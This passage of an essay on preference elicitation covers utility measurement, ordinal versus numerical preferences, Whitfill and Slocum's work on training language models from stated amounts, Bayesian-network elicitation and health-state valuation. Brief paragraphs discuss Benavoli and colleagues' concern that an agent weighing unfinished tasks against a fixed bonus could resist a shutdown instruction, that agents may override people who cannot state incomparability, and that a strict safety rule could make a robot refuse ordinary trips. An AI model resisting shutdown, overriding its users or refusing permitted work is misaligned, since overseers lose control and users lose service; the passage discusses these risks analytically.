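Boutilier's tie-break, which compares the best possible results when the worst ones are equal, handles the lift example. It fails if the two plans differ only in a third situation whose result is neither the best nor the worst. Leximin repairs this completely by comparing the worst results, then the second worst, and so on until it finds a difference. Fargier and Sabbadin show that repairs of this kind amount to special forms of expected utility, although an agent can apply them using only minimum, maximum and order-reversing operations.

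Leximin doesn't use numbers, but it can rank options exactly as an expected utility would. Take three equally likely situations and four levels of result, with penalties of 0, 1, 4 and 16 from best to worst. One worst result then has a larger penalty than three results of the next level up (16 against 12), and the same pattern holds up the scale. Choosing the option with the lowest average penalty therefore gives the same ranking as leximin. The user doesn't have to supply these penalties because the rule fixes them at the values of an extremely cautious person. An agent that uses the rule still makes a judgment about how much worse one outcome is than another, and it makes the same judgment for every user.

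### Price, risk and the size of a mistake

By 2008 Boutilier was himself arguing for numerical utilities. In *Elicitation of Factored Utilities*, Darius Braziunas and Boutilier gave three reasons for wanting them.

First, ranking business class above coach doesn't settle whether a traveller would pay another $400 for it, which a booking agent has to know. A purely ordinal method can handle this if price is one of the attributes and the user compares whole packages, such as a business seat at $900 and a coach seat at $500. But a CP-net that treats seat and price as separate preferences, with no arrow between them, leaves these two packages unranked. Weighing price against quality is therefore a bigger problem for short lists of general preferences than for rankings as such.

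The second reason is risk, where even a complete ranking of outcomes is not enough. The robot that could either fetch C and D or search for B had ranked all three possible results and still couldn't choose.

Third, numbers let an agent estimate how much it could lose by not knowing more. Suppose it knows only that the traveller's utility for business class is between 0.6 and 0.8, and a standby ticket offers a 65 percent chance of first class and otherwise coach. Booking business class loses at most 0.05 compared with the better choice, while taking the standby ticket could lose as much as 0.15. The agent can therefore book business class without asking more questions, unless 0.05 is too much to risk. Minimax regret builds on this kind of calculation. An agent with only a partial ranking can tell that its choice may not be the best one, but not how serious the mistake would be.

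This was a change of emphasis more than a retraction, since Boutilier had granted in 1994 that decision analysis and medicine need numbers. But the hope in the earlier report was to do without numbers for ordinary errands, and buying a ticket under a little uncertainty is such an errand.

### Comparing responses and comparing language models

The same limitation matters for language models, which generate text in response to a prompt. Developers commonly train them on human preferences by showing people two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method using only such choices can always find the model the developer would most prefer.

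The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model A gives the better response to the first prompt, and model B gives the better response to the second. Two developers agree about which response is better in each case but disagree about which prompt matters more, so one prefers model A and the other prefers model B. Both would supply identical comparisons, however many of this kind were collected, so any method that learns from them must choose the same model for both developers and will be wrong for one of them.

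In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, and the other improves spelling and style on two further prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but on their scale the medical correction is worth 100 and each of the other improvements 0.2. Choosing the model with more wins ignores this difference, and a robot that counts violations makes the same mistake when it leaves an engine behind to carry two screws.

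Many training methods infer how strong a preference is from how often people choose one response over another. A response that 95 percent of people prefer counts as a bigger improvement than one that 60 percent prefer. Whitfill and Slocum object that this makes fixing an obvious spelling mistake look as important as removing dangerous medical advice, because nearly everyone will prefer the better response in both cases. Most datasets also contain only one choice for each pair of responses, so there is no frequency to observe.

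Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments, though nobody actually paid. The labellers reported that each item took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer when they named an amount than when they made a simple choice. Whitfill and Slocum then compared direct preference optimization, a standard training method that learns from choices, with a version that learns from the amounts.

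The paper's most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could also say which model they preferred overall. The method that learned from amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.27 percent of 401 cases, and the method that learned from choices did so in 83.29 percent. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the first favoured the preferred model 91.67 percent of the time and the second 33.33 percent. Choices alone were therefore enough in most cases, and the amounts helped in the minority where labellers preferred different models on different prompts.

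The gains from full training on the same kind of data were smaller. On new pairs, a model trained on amounts matched people's choices about as often as one trained on choices (51.6 against 51.1 percent). When Whitfill and Slocum gave more weight to pairs for which people would pay more, the model trained on amounts did better (56.7 against 52.8 percent). It did worse on style (55.6 against 66.7 percent), which fits the idea that it had learned to put important corrections first. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4, its win rate was 5.9 percent, against 3.8 percent for the model trained on choices. That is a relative gain of 55 percent, but the model was small and lost most of its comparisons with either kind of training.

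Whitfill and Slocum also prove that, with enough data, the amounts of money people state do identify the best model. The proof assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a person and that the stated amounts are accurate. Even so, their labellers supplied a measure of strength with little extra effort, which weakens Boutilier's claim that users can't easily provide one. The questions were easier than a standard gamble because each compared two concrete responses and involved no odds.

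### Getting strength from comparisons and commands

Defenders of qualitative methods can answer that a plain comparison may carry information about how strong a preference is. The question "Should I bring C and D now, or look for B?" contains no numbers, but the user's answer depends on both how much better A and B would be and how likely the search is to succeed. Utilities themselves are derived from comparisons of this sort. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem does not rule out such comparisons, since it concerns comparisons of responses to a single prompt. Their labellers also made an ordinal judgement when they said which of two whole models they preferred, and that judgement settled the question.

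But whole plans are harder to compare than single results, and there are more of them. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that someone might need weeks to decide which of two complete language models they prefer. With three possible results and three possible vans, the robot could face 27 plans, and with ten situations, 3^10 = 59,049. Stating the odds in the question makes the answer useful for other decisions, which is why the standard gamble includes them. Comparisons between plans can replace numerical answers, but they require users to weigh value against likelihood, a task Boutilier hoped to spare them.

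A command can provide some of this calibration without the agent asking a question. If a user says "never run across the freeway to save five minutes", the agent learns that the chance of being hit, multiplied by the harm, outweighs the value of the five minutes. It can safely extend the command to a busier road or a smaller time saving. It can't tell whether the user thinks a collision is likely, or unlikely but terrible, so it doesn't know what to do on a quiet street, or on the freeway when someone needs urgent help. Each command gives one inequality, and the agent needs more of them to decide cases where the risk is lower or the reward is higher.

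A user could instead give safety absolute priority over time. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, recommend this kind of priority for instructions to shut down an AI agent. If obeying earned only a fixed bonus in utility, enough unfinished tasks could together be worth more than the bonus. Under their proposal, the agent therefore compares its options first by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers the tasks only to break ties.

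A strict rule works for shutdown because the agent can usually tell whether it is complying. It works badly for risks that never fall to zero. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with a strict rule against killing might refuse to drive out for coffee, since any drive could cause a fatal accident. A pedestrian agent with an equally strict rule about its own safety would have similar trouble crossing the street.

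### Combining qualitative remarks with a few numbers

An agent can also start with the user's general remarks and use numbers only when those remarks don't settle a decision. The remarks are easier to state, explain and revise than numbers, but numbers let the agent weigh risks quantitatively.

In the delivery example, the robot knows from the user's ranking that the utility of delivering C and D lies between 0 (nothing delivered) and 1 (A and B delivered). If one option is at least as likely as another to reach each level of the ranking, it has at least as high an expected utility for every set of numbers that fits the ranking, so the robot can choose it without asking the user. But suppose the robot must choose between delivering C and D for certain and a search that has a 40 percent chance of delivering A and B and otherwise delivers nothing. The better choice then depends on whether the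 utility of C and D is above or below 0.4. The robot can find out with one question, whether the user would rather have C and D for certain or a 40 percent chance of A and B, and doesn't need to learn the exact utility.

The robot did need the 40 percent figure, which might come from delivery records. A hybrid also needs a source of information about how strong preferences are. The utilities that McGeachie and Doyle compute from ceteris paribus statements can't supply it, because they represent only a preference order. A hybrid is sound only if it keeps track of which numbers the user's statements support and asks about the rest when they matter.

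### Leaving some options unranked

Benavoli and colleagues argue that AI agents should be able to represent incomplete preferences, where a person thinks neither of two options is better but doesn't think they are equally good. They model such a person as having several utility functions, for example one for cost and one for fairness. One option is better than another only if it is better on every function. In one of their examples, one option scores 9.47 on the first function and 3.05 on the second, and another scores 9.1 and 8.88. The person can't rank them, so an agent should keep both.

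They are particularly concerned about agents that make people choose anyway. A person might then weight the two functions differently on different occasions, and so pick the first option on Monday and the second on Tuesday. An agent that assumes a single utility function will interpret this as error. In their model, the agent can act on its own, do nothing or let the person decide. If it is certain about what the person wants and thinks that they make mistakes, letting them decide is never its best choice. A reasonable person can thus lose control over the agent because the questions didn't let them say that two options are incomparable. When people can say so, deferring to a rational person is at least as good as any other action.

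This is a good reason to let people decline a comparison. Letting them decline also answers part of Boutilier's fourth claim, that users may not know the answers to an agent's questions, because the agent no longer has to invent a preference for them. But it doesn't settle what the agent should do. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that when the functions conflict, the robot remains undecided and takes no action. That may be acceptable if the user is nearby and has time to choose. If the robot has half an hour to deliver the parts and can't reach anyone, doing nothing is usually the worst choice.

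Their proposal does not remove numbers either. An agent that follows it must learn two or more utility functions, where a conventional agent learns one. They expect the agent to be more uncertain as a result, and so to defer to people more often. An agent without complete preferences may therefore ask people more questions, though each would be easier to answer honestly.

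## What happens when people are asked

Two of Boutilier's four claims are about people. He says that users have no numerical utilities or probabilities ready but can state comparisons, and that they may not know the answers to an agent's questions. Psychologists and economists have tested people on such questions for more than fifty years, and engineers and health researchers have kept records of projects that collected hundreds of numbers from people. The experiments largely support his claim about numbers, but people in them had similar trouble with comparisons, which his method relies on.

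### Two lottery questions, two utilities

An agent can ask someone for the probability that would make a lottery as good as a sure amount, which is called a standard gamble, or it can fix the probability and ask for the sure amount. Suppose someone says that $80 for certain is as good as an even chance of $200 or nothing. If the agent later offers the $80 and asks what chance of $200 would match it, the answer should be 50 percent. Both answers put the utility of $80 halfway between those of nothing and $200.

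John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker tested this in *Probability versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985). They asked people for the sure amount that matched an even gamble, and in a later session offered each person that same amount and asked for the matching probability. Many people did not answer 50 percent. When the gamble involved only gains, the answers tended to be above 50 percent, so people looked more cautious in the standard gamble than when they named a sure amount. If the person in the example now asks for a 60 percent chance, the agent has two utilities for $80, 0.5 and 0.6, and expected utility theory has no rule for choosing between them.

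One explanation is that people come to think of the sure $80 as theirs. The gamble then looks to them like a chance to win another $120 or lose $80, and most people dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size.

Certainty also has a pull of its own. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in *Prospect Theory* (1979), asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 percent chance of 4,000. Eighty percent took the sure amount. When the choice was between a 25 percent chance of 3,000 and a 20 percent chance of 4,000, 65 percent preferred the 4,000. With the utility of nothing set at 0, the two majorities imply

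$$u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.25\,u(3000) < 0.2\,u(4000).$$

Multiplying the second inequality by four gives the reverse of the first, so no utilities fit both. This pattern is called the certainty effect. Cutting a probability from 100 to 80 percent bothers people more than cutting it from 25 to 20 percent, although both cuts reduce it by a fifth.

The effect distorts standard gambles because one of the two options is always certain. Suppose the traveller from the earlier example really values business class at 0.7, but an 80 percent chance of first class feels to them like 70 percent. They will insist on an 80 percent chance before giving up a certain business seat, so the agent will record 0.8. This error may do no harm. The standby ticket, with its 50 percent chance of first class and 40 percent chance of business, is better than a confirmed business seat as long as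 the utility of business class is below about 0.83, so an agent that recorded 0.8 would still choose the ticket, but one that recorded 0.85 would turn it down.

In his thesis, *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, Hines (2011) applied this worry to AI. He showed that the usual way of eliciting utilities can conflict with cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities, and proposed a different kind of gamble question that is compatible with it.

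### Cancelling the distortion

Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published another repair, the trade-off method, in 1996. It compares two gambles, neither of which is certain, and keeps the same probabilities throughout. For example, an agent might first ask what prize *x*₁ makes these two coin tosses equally good:

- *x*₁ on heads and $10 on tails
- $100 on heads and $20 on tails

Suppose the person says $115. The agent then replaces the $100 with $115 and asks for a new prize *x*₂ in place of *x*₁. Suppose the answer is $135. Let *w* be the weight the person gives to heads and *v* the weight they give to tails, whether or not these equal one half. The two answers mean

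$$w\,[u(115) - u(100)] = v\,[u(20) - u(10)] = w\,[u(135) - u(115)].$$

The weight *w* cancels, so going from $100 to $115 adds as much utility as going from $115 to $135. Repeating the question produces a series of amounts equally spaced in utility. The agent doesn't need to know how the person distorts probabilities, or even what the probabilities are.

The method needs an outcome that the agent can adjust by small amounts, such as money or minutes of delay. It can measure how much worse a 5:30 delivery is than a 5:10 delivery, but it can't be used on the arrival of part B, which either happens or doesn't. Each answer also becomes part of the next question, so a mistake in the first answer shifts all the later ones.

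The utilities people give also depend on whether the method uses lotteries at all. *Probability elicitation for belief networks* (Renooij, 2001) reviews studies in which people gave consistently lower utilities when they marked outcomes on a scale than when they valued them by standard gambles. People also gave consistently different values when they compared a gamble with a certainty than when they compared it with another lottery.

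### Comparisons are noisy too

The people in these experiments struggled with amounts and probabilities, which Boutilier could take as support. But people also struggle with plain choices. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (1994), John Hey and Chris Orme had 80 people choose one gamble from each of 100 pairs, then repeat the choices on another day. About a quarter of the choices changed.

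If each answer has the same independent chance *e* of going against the person's real preference, two answers to the same question disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). A disagreement rate of 25 percent then implies an error rate of about 15 percent. At that rate, the 8,770 comparisons needed to rank 1,024 worlds would include almost 1,300 wrong answers. A numerical agent that narrows down a utility with seven yes/no questions would get seven correct answers only a third of the time. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer would cut the error rate to about 6 percent.

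These figures probably overstate how often people reverse the preferences they express in everyday remarks. Many of Hey and Orme's gambles were close in value, and a tea drinker is unlikely to change their mind about tea a quarter of the time. But a complete ranking of worlds contains many close calls, because it places each world beside the ones closest to it in value.

Noise averages out over enough answers. The preference reversals that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 do not. One of their pairs of bets was:

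| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

People first chose between the bets in each pair and later priced each bet separately. In one experiment, 127 of 173 people (73 percent) priced the long shot higher in every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

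This probably happens because people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds, but focus more on the odds when choosing between bets. An agent that ranks the bets by people's choices therefore gets the opposite order from one that ranks them by people's prices. Asking again doesn't help, because each method tends to give the same result as before.

Many psychologists conclude that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever the question makes prominent. On this view, users may be as unsure about unfamiliar comparisons as about lotteries, but they will usually answer anyway. A statement like "I prefer tea when it rains" is safer to rely on because it draws on experience of many rainy afternoons. The same person may never have considered whether they would rather have a cold office with tea or a warm one with coffee.

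In *When Is It Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Nihar Shah and colleagues paid online workers to judge items either by scoring them or by comparing two at a time. Comparisons were typically faster and contained less error per answer, but each also carried less information, so scores can still be the better choice when their noise is low enough. Many of the tasks, such as judging people's ages from photographs, had correct answers, which preferences do not have. The difference in speed can also be small. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers named amounts of money almost as quickly as they made simple choices.

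An experiment can isolate the effect of a question's wording because the same person answers both versions. But it usually covers only a few sums of money in a session or two, so it reveals little about how much work it takes to build a whole model. Project records show that work, including the preparation and false starts, but they rarely allow a comparison between methods because hardly anyone builds the same system twice.

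### Nine hundred probabilities in ten hours

Computer scientists at Utrecht University kept an unusually full record while building a Bayesian network with two specialists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute. The network was meant to help choose treatments for cancer of the oesophagus, the tube that carries food to the stomach. *Probabilities for a probabilistic network* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2002) reports that the part for working out the stage of a patient's cancer had 39 variables and needed 900 probabilities.

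The team first looked for numbers that would not require anyone's judgement. The hospital had too few patients with this cancer to estimate them from records. Published papers often gave the reverse of the probability the network needed, such as the share of patients who smoke instead of the chance that a smoker develops the cancer. The team therefore had to rely on the two specialists, who had little experience of expressing their knowledge as probabilities.

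The standard methods worked poorly. Mathematical notation confused the specialists. The team asked them to imagine 100 patients with a particular combination of features, but they couldn't because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. When the specialists marked several probabilities on one line, they tended to space the marks neatly.

The team also tried matching bets, such as pairing a lottery on whether a tumour was longer than 10 cm with a lottery of known odds. The specialists found many of the gambles hard to imagine because the situations were rare or unethical; Renooij gives the example of winning a two-week holiday if a patient dies. Each answer also took so long that the team judged the method infeasible for thousands of probabilities, even with more training. The team had spent more than a year, on and off, on methods that didn't work.

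They then designed their own. Each question described a patient in a sentence or two, for instance someone with a tumour of a certain shape less than 5 cm long, and asked how likely it was that the tumour had reached a particular layer of the oesophagus wall. Next to it was a vertical scale with words on one side and numbers on the other:

| Words | Number |
|---|---|
| (almost) certain | 100 |
| probable | 85 |
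| expected | 75 |
| fifty-fifty | 50 |
| uncertain | 25 |
| improbable | 15 |
| (almost) impossible | 0 |

The words came from earlier studies in which people listed the expressions they used, ranked them and judged how close in meaning they were. The specialists relied on the words when they felt unsure and on the numbers when the case was familiar. They took "improbable" to mean 5 percent or less, because oncologists avoid telling patients that anything is impossible. They could still show what they meant because the scale had both words and numbers.

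The team obtained all 900 probabilities in five interviews of about two hours each. They also spent about ten hours preparing for each interview and two to five hours processing the answers from it, which adds 60 to 75 hours across the five. Van der Gaag and colleagues report a rate of 150 to 175 probabilities an hour. That rate must exclude part of the interview time, since 900 probabilities in ten hours is 90 an hour.

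Many of the 900 also needed no separate judgement. The definition of the cancer's stages fixed 144 of them, and the team calculated another 241 from "trends". The specialists might say, for example, that patients with ulcerating tumours were 10 percent worse off than patients with otherwise similar tumours of another shape. The team took this to mean that a tenth of the patients at each depth of invasion would move one level deeper. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the four depths would then become 0.36, 0.31, 0.21 and 0.12. The team could therefore calculate four probabilities from one remark, much as a conditional preference replaces many comparisons.

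The qualitative part of the network took longer than the numbers. Choosing the variables and working out how they influenced each other took 11 interviews of two to four hours. An earlier account, *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 1999), reports that this work took about two years, with a two-hour interview every two or three weeks. An agent that reasons without numbers needs the same kind of structure, so building one would spare specialists only the shorter part of the work.

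The specialists' answers were usable but rough. The team could estimate 368 of the probabilities independently from hospital records, and 250 of the specialists' answers (68 percent) fell within the 95 percent confidence interval of the estimate. This was a lenient test, because the intervals were 0.25 wide on average. The scale may also have biased answers towards its printed numbers. The specialists said they would have liked an extra mark at 40 percent, but they gave that answer only seven times.

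The network initially identified the recorded stage for 80 of 156 patients, or 51 percent. After the team corrected errors in the patients' records and added three missing variables for diagnostic tests, it identified the stage for 132 patients, or 85 percent. The team tested the improved network on the same patients whose records had revealed its faults, so 85 percent may overstate its accuracy. But most of the apparent improvement came from better records and a more complete diagram, while the probabilities were still rough first estimates.

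The project supports Boutilier's complaint about calibration by lotteries, since two motivated experts found the method unworkable. But it doesn't support giving up numbers, because the same experts supplied them fairly comfortably when the questions were in familiar terms. The experts were describing their own profession, though, and had ten hours available, while a robot's user may have neither that familiarity with the subject nor that much time.

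### How exact the probabilities have to be

If rough numbers are good enough, asking for them takes much less effort. *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues, 1996) tests whether they are by deliberately adding errors to the probabilities in networks that diagnose liver and bile disease. *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 1996) explains the design and results.

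They used three networks, with 42, 146 and 245 variables. The numbers in them already had a partly qualitative origin, because the medical database behind them rated how often a disease causes a symptom on a five-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings into probabilities. To spoil a probability *p*, they calculated its log-odds, added a random error *e* with a standard deviation σ of 1, 2 or 3, and converted the result back:

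$$\log_{10}\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p} + e.$$

An error of 1 in the base-10 log-odds multiplies the odds by ten, and an error of −1 divides them by ten, so a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.98 or 0.29. The researchers made ten noisy copies of each network for each noise level and each of three types of probability. They then diagnosed simulated patients, in 291,200 runs, and recorded the average probability that the networks assigned to the true state of each disease.

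The noise lowered this score only modestly. The score fell most when the noise was in the probabilities that link diseases to symptoms, and less when it was in those for how common a disease is or how often a symptom appears without any of the listed causes. Pradhan and colleagues also reduced four grades of severity to "present" and "absent", with no significant effect. Henrion and colleagues concluded that identifying the right diseases, symptoms and connections matters much more than precise numbers, and that experts are more comfortable identifying these than providing numbers.

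This result suggests that an agent can often do well with qualitative knowledge, as Boutilier hoped. But it also weakens his objection to numbers, because users can answer quickly when their answers only need to be roughly right.

However, the score does not capture all of the damage. Suppose that 70 percent of patients with certain symptoms have a disease. One network always gives these patients a probability of 0.7. Another gives a random half of them 1 and the rest 0.4, which also averages 0.7. Both networks have an average score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. But a doctor who operates whenever the probability exceeds 80 percent would operate on half of the second network's patients and none of the first's, even though all the patients have the same symptoms. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can give a noisy network a higher score for departing from the original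 probabilities.

They also warn that networks used for prediction may be more sensitive than networks used for diagnosis. In diagnosis, the symptoms together can be such strong evidence for a disease that errors in the individual probabilities hardly matter. A robot deciding whether to search for part B is making a prediction, often from a single doubtful number. Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, argue that differences in sensitivity measured with this kind of noise may be valid only while the noisy values form a single cluster. In the experiment, the values pile up near 0 and 1 at all three noise levels.

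The oesophagus network was much more sensitive. Van der Gaag and Renooij (2001), in *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, varied its probabilities one at a time for each of 156 patients. One of these was the probability that a scan wrongly shows a tumour invading the space between the lungs, originally set at 0.05. Lowering it by 0.002 changed the most likely cancer stage for one patient. For other patients, one probability of 0.02 could rise by 0.15 before the most likely stage changed, and another could take any value from 0 to 1 without changing it.

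The two findings are compatible. A change of 0.002 can reverse the order of two stages only if they are almost equally likely. The slopes that van der Gaag and Renooij report imply that the two leading stages for that patient were at most about half a percentage point apart. Such a reversal barely affects the average score in the liver experiments, but it could change the patient's treatment if the doctor looks only at the most likely stage. A doctor who weighs both stages by their probabilities would see almost no difference. An agent that reasons from what is normally the case is like the first doctor, because it acts on the most plausible situation and ignores how close the next most plausible one was.

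*Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks*, a later paper by van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues, points out that the liver networks had a relatively simple structure and that analyses of other real networks have since found very high sensitivities. How precise the numbers must be therefore depends on the network, the patient and the decision.

Asking only for a ranking of probabilities doesn't remove the problem. Danielson, Ekenberg and Paulsson (2018), in *Utilizing Surrogate Numbers for Probability Elicitation*, study formulas that turn rankings into numbers. One of them gives three ranked events probabilities of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. In their example, a software team can either rewrite a system in C or look for a better version of its current language, Prolog. The team ranks the results of each option by likelihood and all of the results by value. One formula then gives Prolog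 a higher expected value (0.19) than C (0.16).

The team then states how big the differences are, using grades such as "slightly more probable" and "much more probable". Prolog's most likely result, which is also the worst of all, is that only fragments are ready on time. The grades raise the probability of this result from 0.52 to 0.66, and Prolog's expected value falls to 0.14. The decision changes from Prolog to C, without the team having to name any probabilities.

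Comparing probabilities in pairs can also require many questions. Renooij describes a method that asks for the relative likelihood of every pair of events, which for 100 events means 4,950 comparisons. Sorting the events by likelihood would take at most 573 comparisons, but that is still several times as many questions as asking for the 100 probabilities directly.

### Valuing 3,125 states of health

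The largest records of people supplying utilities come from health economics. Patients filling in the EQ-5D-5L questionnaire rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each on five levels from no problems to extreme problems. This gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states of health. To compare treatments, health agencies need a utility for every state. Full health has a value of 1, being dead has a value of 0, and states that people consider worse than being dead have negative values.

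Researchers usually find these values with the time trade-off, which replaces the odds of a standard gamble with years of life. *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study for Trinidad and Tobago* describes the procedure. A person chooses between ten years in some state of health and a shorter life in full health. The interviewer changes the length of the healthy life after each choice until the person finds the two lives equally good. If that happens at seven years, the state is worth 0.7.

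For states worse than being dead, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten years in the poor state. Someone who finds these twenty years as good as six healthy years alone would give up four healthy years to avoid ten in the poor state, so the state's value is −0.4.

Each participant values only a small fraction of the states. In the study for England, *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin and colleagues, 2018), each participant completed ten time trade-offs and seven choices between two states. Devlin and colleagues used data from 996 people to fit a model with 20 parameters, one for each of the four levels below "no problems" on each of the five dimensions.

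The study valued 86 states directly, or fewer than 3 percent, and critics objected both to this limited coverage and to the answers themselves. *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) lists the main complaints: participants found the tasks difficult, some gave higher values to worse states of health, and many answers clustered at easy values such as 1, 0.5 and 0. The researchers who ran the study disputed some of these criticisms, but NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, advised against using the values.

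Rowen and colleagues therefore planned a new study with more supervision, using about 13 interviewers instead of 48 and checking their work weekly. If 40 percent or more of an interviewer's sessions broke the rules, the researchers would retrain that interviewer and drop their data. Participants would practise first. After answering, they would see the ranking their answers implied and mark any answers they would reconsider. This last step combines a numerical question with a comparison, so that each can expose mistakes in the other.

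*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) reports the completed study, which used 1,200 interviews to value 102 of the 3,125 states, or about 3.3 percent. According to a summary, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), each person valued ten states, which makes about 12,000 valuations, or roughly 118 per state. Valuing all 3,125 states as thoroughly would take nearly 37,000 interviews.

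The researchers estimated the other states with a statistical model that accounts for some people giving higher values overall and for answers being unable to go below −1. The worst state was valued at −0.567. The interviews took place in 2023, and NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the values, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* by the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI).

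Using only 102 states is enough if we assume additivity, meaning that severe pain lowers the value of a life by the same amount whether or not the person can walk. Critics of the English study pointed out that its choice of states couldn't reveal interactions between such problems. Rowen and colleagues reply that they know of no evidence that a value set needs these interactions, and that a design able to estimate all of them would require an unmanageable number of states. As with the ten yes/no attributes earlier, testing the assumption fully would take about as much work as doing without it.

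Dividing the valuations among 1,200 people keeps each person's share small, but it produces values for the British public as a whole. To fit even the additive model to a single patient, an agent would have to estimate 20 parameters. The patient would need to give at least 20 valuations, twice as many as each participant gave, and more to allow for mistakes. An agent could start from the public's values instead, but a patient who would give up far more than most people to be free of pain would need a way to tell it so.

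## Asking only the questions that could change the decision

The researchers who valued health states needed a figure for all 3,125, because they couldn't know which treatments health agencies would later compare. An agent with one decision to make can ask far fewer questions. Braziunas and Boutilier give the example of an agent helping a traveller choose between two flights. The agent has learned that Flight A is worth between $800 and $1,000 to the traveller, and Flight B between $980 and $1,200. Although both ranges are wide, the agent can already book B. In the worst case, A is worth $1,000 and B only $980, so further questions could gain the traveller at most $20.

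Asking only the questions that could change the decision is the main defense of numerical methods against Boutilier's argument that they require too many questions. He counts at least about one query per possible world, but that is for a complete calibration, which few decisions need.

### What a question is worth

Before asking a question, an agent can estimate how much the answer would improve its decision. In an example modelled on one of Braziunas and Boutilier's, a traveller could take any of three flights. Flight A is slow but spacious, B is fast but cramped, and C is in between. From experience with similar customers, the agent gives a 0.6 probability that the traveller mainly wants speed and 0.4 that they mainly want comfort.

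| Flight | Value if the traveller wants speed (0.6) | Value if the traveller wants comfort (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150 | $500 | $290 |
| B | $440 | $300 | $384 |
| C | $400 | $450 | $420 |

Without asking anything, the agent should book C, which has an expected value of $420. If it first asks whether speed or comfort matters more, it will book B for a traveller who says speed and A for one who says comfort, which raises the expected value to 0.6 × $440 + 0.4 × $500 = $464. The question is therefore worth $44, and the agent should ask it if the traveller would pay less than that to avoid the time and annoyance of answering. A question is worth nothing if the agent would book C whatever the answer, even if the answer reveals a lot about the traveller.

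This approach is called Bayesian elicitation, because the agent starts with probabilities for the user's possible utility functions and updates them after each answer. It can also allow for mistaken answers. If the traveller gives the wrong answer 15 percent of the time, the rate that Hey and Orme's experiment implied, the value of the question falls from $44 to about $11. The agent would still book B after hearing "speed", but after hearing "comfort" it would stay with C, because A is a bad choice if the answer was a mistake.

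In *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000), Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr proposed learning the probabilities of a person's possible utilities from the utilities of similar people. Their method always asks the question with the highest value, and it stops when the expected loss from acting on the current recommendation falls below a chosen threshold.

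### Why planning several questions is hard

An agent that evaluates questions one at a time can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose there is a fourth flight, D, which leaves at night and has a long layover. It is worth $600 to a traveller who minds neither, and nothing to anyone else. The agent thinks there is an even chance that the traveller minds the night departure and, independently, an even chance that they mind the layover. If it asks about only one of these and gets a favourable answer, D's expected value rises to $300, which is still below C's $420. Each question alone is therefore worth nothing. But if the agent can ask both, there is a one in four chance that D is $180 better than C, so the pair is worth $45. Boutilier's qualitative test for observations has the same problem, as in the example of the robot checking the inventory and the storeroom door.

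To avoid this, the agent has to plan ahead. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which an agent chooses a series of actions without seeing everything that determines their results. Here the hidden fact is the user's utility function. The agent's actions are the questions and the final choice, and its observations are the answers. Write *b* for the agent's current probabilities over utility functions, *c*(*q*) for the cost of question *q*, and $b_{q,r}$ for the updated probabilities after answer *r*. The value of being in state *b* is

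$$V(b) = \max\Big\{\max_a EU(a \mid b),\ \ \max_q \Big[\sum_r P(r \mid q, b)\,V(b_{q,r}) - c(q)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The first term is the value of deciding now. The second is the value of asking the best question and continuing from there, so computing it requires repeating the calculation for every possible answer. An agent that plans five questions ahead from a list of 20 yes/no questions has to consider almost 60 million sequences of questions and answers. Real problems are harder because the questions can include lotteries with any odds and there are infinitely many possible utility functions. Agents therefore usually look only one or two questions ahead, and may miss useful combinations like the two questions about D.

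### Limiting the worst mistake

An agent with no reliable probabilities can use minimax regret instead. Suppose it knows only that each flight is worth something between the two figures in the table, and that the three values can vary independently. The maximum regret of a flight is the most the traveller could lose by taking it instead of the best alternative:

$$MR(x) = \max_{u}\Big[\max_{y} u(y) - u(x)\Big],$$

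where *u* ranges over every utility function that fits what the agent knows.

| Flight | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value of a rival | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150 | $450 (C) | $300 |
| B | $300 | $500 (A) | $200 |
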